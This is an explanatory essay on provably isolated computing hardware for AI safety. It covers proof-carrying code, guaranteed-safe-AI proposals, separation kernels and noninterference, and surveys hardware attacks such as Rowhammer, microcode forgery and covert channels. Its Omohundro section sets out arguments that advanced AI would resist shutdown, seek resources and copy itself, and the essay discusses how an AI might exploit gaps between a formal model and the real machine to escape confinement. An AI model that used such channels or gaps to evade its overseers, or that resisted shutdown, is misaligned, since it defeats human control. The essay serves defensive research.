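# Provably Isolated Computing Hardware and the Separation of Hardware from Software in Safety-Critical AI

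## Background: what hardware and software share, and why some want to separate them

Provably isolated computing hardware is equipment whose physical design limits what the programs running on it can do, with a mathematical proof that the limits hold. Isolation means that one part of a system can affect or learn about another only through channels the designers allowed. Operating systems on laptops and phones already isolate programs from one another. Researchers who propose provable isolation for AI safety want stronger guarantees, because they assume an opponent that may be better than the designers at finding gaps. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose turning chips, robots and DNA synthesizers into "provably compliant hardware", meaning devices that act only after checking that a formal rule permits the action.

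### A program reads a file

A program that reads a text file from a disk is made up of instructions from the processor's instruction set. This set is the list of commands a processor offers to programs, with the documented effect of each, such as adding two numbers, loading a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program. An ordinary program has no instruction that accesses the disk directly. The textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* points out that a malicious program that could write to the disk directly could alter the file holding the operating system, and the altered version would run the next time the machine started.

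The program therefore has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the processor enforces this with privilege levels. RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, has three: machine mode for starting the computer, supervisor mode for the kernel and user mode for everything else. MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*, runs on RISC-V and is small enough to follow in detail. The program places its request in the processor's registers and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches to supervisor mode and jumps to an address the kernel chose beforehand. If the program could choose the address, it could enter the kernel just past the security checks. The kernel checks that the program has opened the file for reading and that the memory meant to receive the data belongs to the program. If both are true, a driver, the part of the operating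 system that controls a particular device, writes commands into the disk's control registers. Inside a real disk, a small processor runs firmware, which is software stored in the device to operate it. The disk delivers the data, the kernel copies it to the program's memory, and the processor returns to user mode.

Memory protection relies on a page table, which the hardware uses to translate a program's virtual addresses into physical locations. The table maps memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and each entry has flags for whether a program may read, write or execute the block, and whether user mode may access it at all. The kernel fills in the table, and the hardware applies it to every memory access the processor makes. Isolation therefore depends on both hardware and software, and a single wrong entry can give one program access to another's memory even when the hardware works as designed.

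All of this appears in the processor's documentation. The microarchitecture, the internal machinery with which a chip carries out its instruction set, lies below this documented level. A cache, for instance, keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor, so a second read of the file's contents returns the same bytes sooner. The instruction set specifies which bytes a read returns, but generally not how long the read takes. That timing matters a great deal for secrecy, though it hardly matters for correct results.

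### Where software reaches into the hardware

Most processors no longer leave the factory in their final form. Chipmakers correct faults after sale with microcode updates, low-level patches that change how the chip carries out instructions. The operating system or firmware loads these updates, normally only if the maker has signed them, as TechSpot explains. In February 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) relayed an advisory from Google's security team, which had found that several generations of AMD processors checked these signatures with an insecure hash function. This allowed an attacker with administrator rights to write new microcode. Google's demonstration patch made the instruction for random numbers return 4 every time, though it also marked the number as invalid so that correctly written programs would reject it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign*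 (2026) lists five processor generations as affected and notes that a complete repair needs new firmware from the computer's manufacturer, since the fault sits below the operating system. On a machine with such a patch, a proof about a program that assumed random numbers would no longer hold, even if the program itself had not changed.

Less obviously, software can cause hardware errors through power settings. On many processors, privileged software sets the voltage and clock speed to save energy, and a circuit with too little voltage for its speed makes errors. Drivers can also bypass the processor's memory protection. When a disk delivers a file, it usually writes the data into main memory without the processor's help, which is called direct memory access. The processor's page table does not govern that write, so a driver that gives the disk a wrong address can make it overwrite the kernel,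 unless the machine has a separate unit that restricts devices and the kernel has set that unit up correctly.

Programs also share parts of the chip. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) lists the caches, the store of recent address translations, the predictor that guesses which way a program will branch, and the interconnect between cores and memory. One program's activity changes the contents or load of these parts, which affects how fast other programs run. When programs share memory chips, one can even change another's data. Very rapid access to one row of memory cells can drain charge from the next row and flip a bit there, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight such flips on an NVIDIA graphics processor of a type that cloud companies rent out, and shows that a single flip in the right place reduced the accuracy of image-recognition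 models by 56 to 80 percent. The attacking program never wrote to the victim's memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes a later attack that used flipped bits to corrupt the graphics processor's page tables and gain full control of the host computer.

### Models, attackers and leaks

A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, about which one can prove theorems. In the file example, the model might contain the kernel's code, the page tables and the contents of memory, and a theorem might state that no sequence of requests lets a program read a file it has no right to. A proof of that theorem applies to the physical machine only if the model fits the machine, and a model can easily leave out microcode, voltage and leaking charge.

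A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker runs programs on the graphics processor with ordinary user rights, that the victim's data lies in the same memory bank, and that error correction is off. The last assumption limits their result, and they left attacks with error correction on to future work. Readers learn little from a claim that graphics memory "is vulnerable", or that some other system "is secure", unless the threat model is given too.

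The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, counts hardware, firmware and software. When the program reads its file, the base includes the processor, the kernel, the code that starts the machine and any device with direct access to memory. It may also include the tools that built the kernel. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) recalls how Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions) that would plant a back door in Unix and in every new copy of the compiler. The source code of both would show no trace of it, so a correctness proof about the source code would have missed it.

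Information can also leave a system by routes that nobody built for that purpose. Ge and colleagues distinguish two such routes by the sender's role. In a side channel, the sender is an unwitting victim whose normal operation reveals information through timing or another unintended signal. In a covert channel, the sender cooperates with the receiver by deliberately encoding a message, which makes it the worst case for how much information can escape.

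A program can create a covert channel just by reading a file. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which introduced the term, describes a confined program that handles confidential data and can read certain files but not write to them. Suppose the operating system prevents any program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The confined program holds the file open to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0. A cooperating program tries to open the same file for writing and detects the signal by whether the attempt fails. Two more files let the programs synchronize, so they can transmit a message of any length even though the confined program writes nothing. Lampson classified this as a storage channel and reserved "covert" for effects such as the load a program puts on the machine, but later usage covers both.

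Lampson also gave a rule that would stop every leak: a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He called it impractical because it forbids requests to the operating system, even to read a file. His alternative was to find every channel and block it, or at least limit how much it can carry, but he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Much of the later work on isolation can be read as an attempt to improve on this approach.

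### Omohundro's constraints

Omohundro came to hardware limits through an argument about goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The usual example, given in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games without power, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. More computing power and money would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, by breaking into other computers if necessary. It also has reasons to copy itself, which protects against the loss of any one machine, and to improve its algorithms, which helps in every later game.

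Slides that Omohundro prepared in 2011 put the argument formally. At each time *t* a rational system picks the action *a* that maximizes

Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_{t−1}, *a*, and rational actions thereafter),

where the S are its sensations, the A its past actions, U the utility it assigns to a whole history and P the probability of that history; the sum runs over possible futures. If every future without power scores low, an action that prevents disconnection beats one that permits it. The slides state as theorems that rational systems resist shutdown and seek resources, on the assumptions that the system's mind stands outside its environment and that its actions are effective and have a cost. These are strong assumptions. The exact calculation also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so that no real machine performs it. Omohundro concedes that real systems are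 irrational and replies that they are not arbitrarily so, because evolution, markets or engineers shape them towards some purpose. That seems right as far as it goes, but it supports a tendency of uncertain strength and not a theorem about any system that someone has built.

At first Omohundro had little faith in barriers. In a March 2008 talk, published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he considered using operating-system protections to keep a system from changing its own code, and predicted that the system would treat them "as problems to solve". By 2011 he was asking for a different kind of barrier, one backed by proof. The slides list the properties he wanted: a program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, reliably shuts down in specified conditions, and limits its self-improvement to specified types. A fifth property requires any computation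 the program starts to respect the same limits, so the program cannot avoid them by starting a helper program. The 2013 text keeps the first four as examples of what early systems should provably obey. These properties closely match the drives, since a program tied to specified hardware cannot spread copies of itself and one with a fixed resource budget cannot acquire more.

One attraction of this approach is that it does not depend on the theory that inspired it. According to the 2013 text, engineers can in principle impose such constraints on any system, whatever its goals, so a sceptic about drives could still want them as protection against bugs or human misuse. But if the drives are real, the system has a motive to escape the constraints. Omohundro wrote that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", and such a system would look for states in which the model misdescribes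 the machine. His example was an attack in which one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) recovered another's decryption key through the instruction cache. This was the 2008 objection applied to the model instead of the barrier. He therefore wanted systems whose goals favour obeying the constraints, an external proof that they do obey, and, as a fallback, automatic shutdown whenever conditions leave tight bounds. Even then, he expected only probabilistic guarantees for physical systems.

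Omohundro expected this design work to be hard enough to need help from AI, and he proposed getting that help safely in stages. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compares the plan to building a stone arch, which is stable only when complete, so masons first put up a wooden form to hold the stones. In the slides, the form is S₁, a heavily limited system with provable safety properties that runs on today's standard hardware. People would use S₁ to design better hardware that is easier to model formally, and a successor, S₂, with fewer constraints and stronger proofs. S₂ would then help design S₃, and the process would continue. S₁ would also help people work out human values and defences against dangerous systems.

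The weak point is probably the first step. According to the same slides, today's hardware "is not designed for accurate formal modeling", and S₁ has to run on it. Everything built afterwards therefore depends on the least reliable hardware model. However, S₁ is also the most restricted system in the series and presumably the least able to exploit an error. The plan assumes that S₁ could be weak enough to be safe and still capable enough to design its successor.

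### Two senses of limiting manufacturing hardware

Proposals to limit "manufacturing hardware" can mean restricting the machines that make things, or restricting the production of computers so that AI has fewer or weaker machines to run on. Tegmark and Omohundro propose both. In their scheme, a DNA synthesizer would not run without a proof of safety, and robots and factories would be subject to similar checks, so an AI that had designed a virus would still be unable to have it made. They also propose securing chip factories, which fall into both categories, along with their supply chains, and add that control of that sector could slow the advance of the most capable AI.

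The second sense has more drastic versions. The essay *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI* proposes to stop making powerful chips and remove the existing ones. It judges a single Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, almost certainly safe. It calls restricting hardware an engineering control and restricting which programs may run an administrative one. A chip that blocks unapproved programs would not fit this division, since it restricts programs by engineering. *Keep the Future Human* argues for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, because it considers computing power much easier to control than what complex software can do.

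### Isolated from what, against whom, in which model

Calling a system "isolated" is incomplete unless we know what the system is isolated from. A program may have no access to other programs' memory but still have a network connection, or have no network connection but still share a cache. A limit on resources, such as Omohundro's, is a different kind of restriction, and a program can stay fully within it while sending messages to anyone.

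The protection a system needs depends as much on the opponent as on the boundary. Ge and colleagues design for two situations. In a public cloud, customers' programs can communicate with the outside world anyway, so covert channels can't be prevented and the aim is to stop one customer from spying on another who is unaware of it. In the confinement case, the program holding the secret is the one suspected of leaking it. Ge and colleagues then allow only one security domain to run at a time, because concurrent programs could signal through the memory bus. An AI that might try to pass information out belongs to the confinement case, so protection that a bank accepts for its rented servers may be far too weak for it.

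A proof holds only within a particular model. The small kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions they depend on. The hardware must work as the model predicts and stay within its operating conditions, and devices with direct memory access must be absent or not misbehave. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel. The developers know that it does not, so the proof rules out leaks only through the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

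## Chips that run only programs carrying a checked proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a four-step scheme in which a processor runs a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program obeys a given rule.

1. People write the rule in a formal language. It might require that a program never touch memory outside its own block. AI can help with the wording, but people decide what the rule should be.
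2. An AI writes a program, together with a proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. A small checker, which no AI wrote, goes through the proof line by line.
4. The hardware runs the program if the proof passes. Otherwise it does nothing.

Nobody needs to trust the AI in step 2. An incompetent or hostile AI can produce a faulty proof, which the checker rejects, or a program that does harm the rule allows. Security therefore depends on the rule, the checker and the hardware, and critics doubt that people can write adequate rules for anything as vague as "harm". Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy experts before it can sell a product. Here enforcement would be automatic, because every maker of powerful hardware would have to build in the check. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of speed, since the operating system can record which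 programs have already passed.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of shipping a program with its own proof dates from the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called the package proof-carrying code. They wanted to let ordinary users install small programs inside an operating system's kernel, where a single bad memory access can corrupt the whole system. The usual protections slowed these programs by checking their memory accesses as they ran. Necula and Lee did all the checking before the program started.

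In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user, made up of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but may overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel publishes this as its safety policy and promises to put the address of the user's entry in register r0. In slightly simplified notation, the promise is

rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)),

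where rd(a) means that the program may read address a, wr(a) means that it may write there, and the data word sits 8 bytes after the tag. The user then writes a program of seven instructions that adds 1 to the data word where the tag permits it.

A verification-condition generator turns this program into one logical statement, working backwards from the last instruction. Each load adds the condition that its address is readable, each store that its address is writable, and each branch splits the statement into two cases. The final statement is roughly that whenever the kernel's promise holds, both words are readable, and the data word is writable if the tag is not zero. The user proves the statement and attaches the proof. The kernel runs the generator again on the code it received, so a user can't substitute an easier statement. If someone altered the code on the way, the statement will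 usually have changed and the proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. Checking this example took 1.4 milliseconds.

Necula and Lee also tested four packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which network messages an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they considered a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, and checking one took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters that the kernel interpreted and checked at every step. None of the four contained a loop. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula handled loops by having the programmer supply an invariant for each one, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop.

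A program that Necula and Lee's method proves safe may still leak information through timing. They left the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of their description of the processor, because a complete description would have been too complex to trust. seL4's proofs do not cover timing leaks either.

### How small the checker can be

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol doubles the number of candidates, a blind search for a 40-symbol proof covers about a trillion strings. Splitting the proof into two 20-symbol halves cuts this to about two million, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI that breaks problems into parts to be good at finding proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found that by September 2025, off-the-shelf language models could write both program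 and proof for 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language and 27 percent in another.

Each line of a formal proof cites a rule of logic and the earlier lines it uses, so a checker only has to confirm that applying the rule to those lines gives the new one, which requires no search. Metamath, a public library of formal mathematics, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. In the online discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the proposal, Omohundro described a 350-line version that checks the library's 40,000 theorems in a few seconds.

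However, these few hundred lines establish only that a statement follows from axioms. Something else has to connect the statement to the machine code that will run. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* counts about 26,000 trusted lines in a later system of Necula's, with 1,400 in the proof checker and 23,000 in the verification-condition generator. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines in all, made up of a definition of safety, written in logic, and a C program that checks proofs and loads the code. The paper cites a finding that early Java-enabled web browsers averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the larger system would contain eight or nine such bugs and the smaller one about one. A chip that admits programs by proof would need at least a Metamath-sized checker, plus a formal account of its own instruction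 set and of the rule it enforces, which is still very little code compared with an operating system.

### Contracts for devices

Tegmark and Omohundro propose applying the same kind of check to the actions of devices, and they call the secure hardware that performs it a provable contract. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and an aircraft that will not fly into buildings. The name alludes to blockchain smart contracts, which are agreed code that a network of computers runs automatically. A provable contract could require a cryptographic signature or an unexpired licence instead of a proof about a program. Tegmark and Omohundro propose these contracts partly because an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who control a dangerous facility.

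Rules need updating, and an attacker who can't break a rule may try to replace it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add provable meta-contracts, which control how anyone creates or changes other contracts. A meta-contract might specify a voting procedure for amendments, or require every contract to obey local law. They imagine a top-level meta-contract that encodes basic human values. No higher contract governs changes to this one. If it can't change, nobody can correct a mistake in it, but if it contains its own amendment procedure, whoever can satisfy that procedure controls every contract below it.

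### A cabinet with eight states

A simple example of such a proof involves a hypothetical laboratory X-ray cabinet with a door, a bolt that holds the door shut, and a beam. The door is open or shut, the bolt is in or out, and the beam is on or off, so there are eight possible states. The rule is that the beam is never on while the door is open. The cabinet starts with the door shut, the bolt out and the beam off, and six kinds of step can change its state.

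| Step | Condition | What enforces the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Bolt is out | The bolt itself |
| Shut the door | None | – |
| Push the bolt in | Door is shut | The program, which reads a door sensor |
| Pull the bolt out | Beam is off | The program |
| Switch the beam on | Bolt is in | The program |
| Switch the beam off | None | – |

The proof needs an invariant that is stricter than the rule: if the beam is on, the bolt is in, and if the bolt is in, the door is shut. The rule alone is not enough because it allows the beam to be on with the door shut and the bolt out, and a person could then open the door and break the rule. The proof has to show that the cabinet never reaches that state. Four of the eight states satisfy the invariant, and three checks complete the proof.

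1. The starting state satisfies the invariant. The beam is off and the bolt is out, so neither "if" applies.
2. Every step preserves the invariant. The door opens only with the bolt out, so the second clause does not apply afterwards. The bolt goes in only with the door shut, as the second clause requires. It comes out only with the beam off, and the beam comes on only with the bolt in, so the first clause survives too. Shutting the door or switching the beam off can't break either clause.
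3. The invariant implies the rule. If the beam is on, the bolt is in, and therefore the door is shut.

The rule therefore holds after any number of steps, although the proof covers only six. Suppose an AI offers a faster program that pushes the bolt in without reading the door sensor. With the door open, this program puts the cabinet in a state that violates the second clause, so the second check fails and the chip does not run it. A different invariant would not make it pass, because the program's next command could switch the beam on with the door open.

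If the bolt snaps, somebody can pull the door open while the beam is on. The proof is still valid and would still pass the checker, since neither the program nor the rule has changed. But the proof assumes that the door can't open while the bolt is in, which is no longer true of this cabinet. If an engineer added the new step to the model, the second check would fail, and no other invariant could repair the proof, because the dangerous state has become reachable. The laboratory needs a different cabinet. A door sensor stuck on "shut" would cause a similar failure even with the bolt intact. The program would extend the bolt while the door was open and then switch the beam on, because its inputs showed that every condition had been met.

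### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is probably the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which in their summary means that a statement true in all models has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, they argue, it must be possible to violate a safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how.

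In logic, a "model" of some axioms is any mathematical structure in which those axioms are true. If a property can't be proved from the axioms, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that the property fails in some model, but that model need not describe any real computer. The usual axioms for whole numbers, for instance, also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large numbers. A program that counts upwards without limit could be safe at every ordinary number and still have no safety proof from those axioms, because the safety property fails only in one of these structures. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that such true but unprovable statements exist.

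The argument does hold for devices like the cabinet, because they have a finite number of states. If none of the states that the device can reach from its start is dangerous, the set of those states is an invariant that passes all three checks: it contains the start, no step leads out of it, and it contains no dangerous state. If one of them is dangerous, some sequence of steps leads there. So Tegmark and Omohundro are right that, for a finite formal model that lists every state and step, a property either has a proof or has a violation, and enumeration is enough to show this.

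Enumeration quickly becomes impossible, though. A device with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop has billions of bits. The cabinet's proof is short because two clauses describe its safe states without listing them. Engineers can try to design systems with short invariants, but complexity theory suggests that some safe systems have none. Deciding whether a compactly described finite system can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. If every safe system of this kind had a proof of polynomial length, the answers to every problem in that class could be checked quickly, which few complexity theorists believe.

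A failed search for a proof is therefore weak evidence of danger, because a proof may exist but be too long to find or store. A violation may also exist but be infeasible to reach. For example, an attacker could in principle forge a digital signature by guessing the secret key, so a finite model of the system contains a sequence of steps that ends in a forgery. This is not a practical concern because a correct guess is so unlikely. So cryptographers prove that breaking a scheme takes an infeasible amount of work, usually assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro use this style of proof as their pattern for hardware, and their contracts depend on signatures, but such proofs meet a weaker standard than their completeness argument requires.

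The property being proved may also be the wrong one. *Provably Safe AI* points out that a program can be proved to meet a property that is too weak and still be dangerous, and that people learn little from a missing proof when the property demands more caution than they need.

For a physical machine, the argument also requires that every physical event that matters appear as a step in the model, which no theorem of logic can establish. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 percent after a million steps, which a modern processor takes in well under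 a second. If a hostile program searches for the model's errors, as Omohundro expected, an error rate measured in ordinary use will be far too low.

Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding such errors among the open challenges at the end of their paper. Public claims have sometimes been stronger. Tegmark (2023), in a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, spoke of harm being impossible "according to the laws of physics". Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), the original blog version of the review, notes that a theorem prover may not be able to observe hardware well, but calls this a relatively minor issue. That seems to understate the problem when an adversary is looking for the gap, as the snapped bolt suggests.

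### Why the programs would not be neural networks

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs on proof-checking chips will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then rewrite those algorithms as conventional software with proofs.

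Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish between training a neural network and running it. A network learns well because its output changes smoothly with its weights, so calculus can be used to find how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. This method can't guide a search through ordinary programs. Once training is over, the smoothness is no longer needed, and they see no reason why conventional code that does the same job should be slower than the network.

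Extracting the network's knowledge is harder. A network could write the code itself, much as physicists put what they know about falling objects into equations. But Tegmark and Omohundro concede that converting all its knowledge may take at least human-level intelligence, in which case the safe version would come after the dangerous one. Alternatively, a second AI with access to all of the first one's weights and internal signals could analyse it. Researchers call this kind of analysis mechanistic interpretability. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. One participant in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* doubted that intuitive reasoning has any simpler representation than a mass of weights. If that is true of even some important skills, the extracted program would be as opaque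 as the network it replaced.

Whether a proof-checking chip would run today's models depends on what the proof must show. The code that runs a language model is short and repetitive, and someone could probably prove that it stays within its own memory. A chip that required only this proof would run the model, but the model could still produce any text. A chip that required proof that the model never lies, or never helps to design a weapon, would run no current model, because nobody can yet prove such things about a model's weights. *Provably Safe AI* guesses that requiring safety proofs for advanced graphics processors would in practice pause AI progress for one to ten years.

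The review also notes that if the best hardware runs only proven programs, it can't train the networks that the proposal relies on to discover the algorithms, because training a network means running it many times before anyone has proved anything about it. One solution the review considers is to prove instead that no information about the unfinished network can leave the training run except through the process that checks the network. This approach would depend on the chip's isolation to contain a potentially very capable program.

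### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal now belongs to a wider family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues, including both of them, named "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the X-ray cabinet, the table of steps is the world model, the rule about the open door is the specification, and the three checks serve as the verifier.

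The framework is looser than Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal in two ways. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, whereas they wanted harm to be impossible. The deployed system may also be a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that an AI return each answer with a machine-checkable proof. This approach avoids verifying billions of weights, but it moves the difficulty to the world model, which must predict an output's consequences.

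Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, which needs none because the specification holds in every possible world. They connect Tegmark and Omohundro's approach with level 4, a model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They expect this to require immense computation. They add that even a perfect model of physics would be insufficient, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics alone do not include. For human behaviour, they suggest leaving people's choices open in the model and requiring safety whatever people do. The cabinet's model already does this, since it does not predict when someone will open the door.

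Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans only if the world can be modeled accurately. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan, while a defender's model has to cover every plan the attacker might choose. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that any approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those assumptions. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to write the model down even when the guarantee falls well short of certainty.

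Provably compliant hardware is the bottom layer of the framework. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware. They would therefore start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that have proofs based on physics, then build larger systems whose proofs rely on those of their parts.

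The main public money for this work in Britain comes from the research agency ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple launched the programme, and its original plan set aside £18 million for machine-learning research towards a "gatekeeper", a system that powerful AI would have to pass through before it could act. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency stopped that part because commercial models were improving so quickly that the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The money went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. That also makes Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme less likely to succeed, since it calls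 for a global standard that all powerful hardware follows.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has started with cybersecurity, while hardware security is on a longer list of possible applications. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid and other infrastructure. That month, Tegmark reported that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal. Both projects aim to produce verified software for ordinary chips, which also run unverified programs.

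## Proving that two programs on one processor cannot affect each other

A proof about one program is of little use if another program on the same chip can overwrite its memory, so the barrier between them needs its own proof. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed that this barrier should make a shared machine indistinguishable, to the programs running on it, from separate machines, one for each program, joined only by known wires. Rushby called a small operating system core that achieves this a separation kernel.

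### Rushby's separation kernel

Secure kernels of the 1970s enforced a single policy on the whole system. In military systems, the policy let information flow from a low classification to a higher one but never back, which caused trouble with ordinary jobs such as printing. A print program has to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the policy then forbids it to delete a low-classified file after printing it, because the deletion would carry information downwards. Designers therefore made the print program a "trusted process", exempt from the policy. Real systems needed many such exemptions, and no theory at the time specified what to prove about them.

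Rushby suggested designing the system as if each function had its own box. One of his examples is a device that encrypts messages between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles the computer's unencrypted data, a "black" component handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. Red also has to pass message headers to black unencrypted, so a second line bypasses the encryption unit. Red's software is too large to verify and could send secrets along the bypass, so a small program called a censor checks that everything on the bypass looks like a legitimate header. The censor is the only software that has to be verified, because the boxes are separate and can communicate only through the few wires between them. A large AI program could take red's place, and proposals to run AI under a verified hypervisor (a supervising layer that controls access to memory and devices)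 rest on a similar division. However, Rushby expected the censor only to reduce illicit communication to an acceptable rate, and the rate acceptable for a buggy protocol program may be too high for a capable adversary.

Separate computers cost money, so the separation kernel imitates them on one processor. Rushby described a working example that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, had built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. Each program had a fixed block of memory and its own devices. The kernel passed interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) to the right program and switched to the next program when the current one gave up the processor. It did little else and occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Devices that write directly to memory would have bypassed the machine's memory protection, so the designers excluded them.

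### Noninterference as a formula

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a general definition of the property that such a kernel should have. They called it noninterference. Let s₀ be the system's starting state and α any sequence of actions by the programs on it. Write run(s, α) for the state that α leads to from state s, and obs(u, s) for everything that program u can observe in state s. Finally, let purge(u, α) be the sequence that remains after deleting every action by a program that may not influence u. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every u and every α,

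obs(u, run(s₀, α)) = obs(u, run(s₀, purge(u, α))).

Suppose that red is not allowed to influence black, and that the two take turns: red, black, red, black. Removing red's actions leaves the purged sequence black, black. If black observes the same thing after both sequences, red's actions made no difference to it.

The definition also covers leaks that access rules miss, because it does not depend on files, permissions or any other particular mechanism. In Lampson's file-locking channel, for instance, neither program breaks an access rule. But if we delete the action that opened the file, the other program's attempt to write to it succeeds, so the two sides of the equation differ. A proof attempt would therefore have exposed the channel, provided the model included file locks.

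The equation covers only what the model includes, so if obs omits how long an operation takes, the theorem does not cover timing. The equation also does not limit what a program may send through a channel that the policy allows.

### Proving it one step at a time

There are infinitely many sequences of actions, so a proof has to reduce the equation to single steps, as the invariant did for the X-ray cabinet. For each program u, the prover chooses a relation between states, written s ~ᵤ t and read as "s and t look alike to u". It must be an equivalence relation, so that two states that both look like a third also look like each other. Three local conditions are then enough to prove the equation.

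1. If s ~ᵤ t, then u observes the same thing in s and in t.
2. If s ~ᵤ t, and a program that may influence u performs the same action in both states, the two resulting states still look alike to u.
3. If a program that may not influence u performs an action in s, the resulting state looks to u like s.

This follows from comparing a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged sequence, both starting from s₀. If the next action belongs to a program that may influence u, both runs perform it, and their states still look alike to u. Otherwise, only the full run performs it, and its new state looks to u like its old one. The two runs therefore end in states that look alike to u, so u observes the same thing in both.

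Rushby had already arrived at conditions of this kind in 1981, in a method he called proof of separability. In place of the relation, he used a function for each program that picks out of the real machine's state the part that makes up the program's imaginary private machine. When the real machine executes an instruction for red, red's private machine must change exactly as a separate machine would, and black's must not change at all. Four further conditions deal with devices and control:

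- The effect of red's devices on red's private machine depends only on what the devices do and on that machine's previous state.
- Other programs' devices cannot change red's private machine.
- The output of red's devices depends only on the state of red's private machine.
- The next instruction executed for red depends only on that state too.

These conditions cover interrupts, which earlier methods had left out. The standard method of the time, information flow analysis, tracked each variable's security label but not its value. It could not even verify the operation that switches the processor from red to black, because this operation saves red's registers and loads black's, and so handles data with both labels. The technical report *Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) shows that neither of two established methods was adequate on its own for a toy kernel that isolates its users,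 while proof of separability verified it easily.

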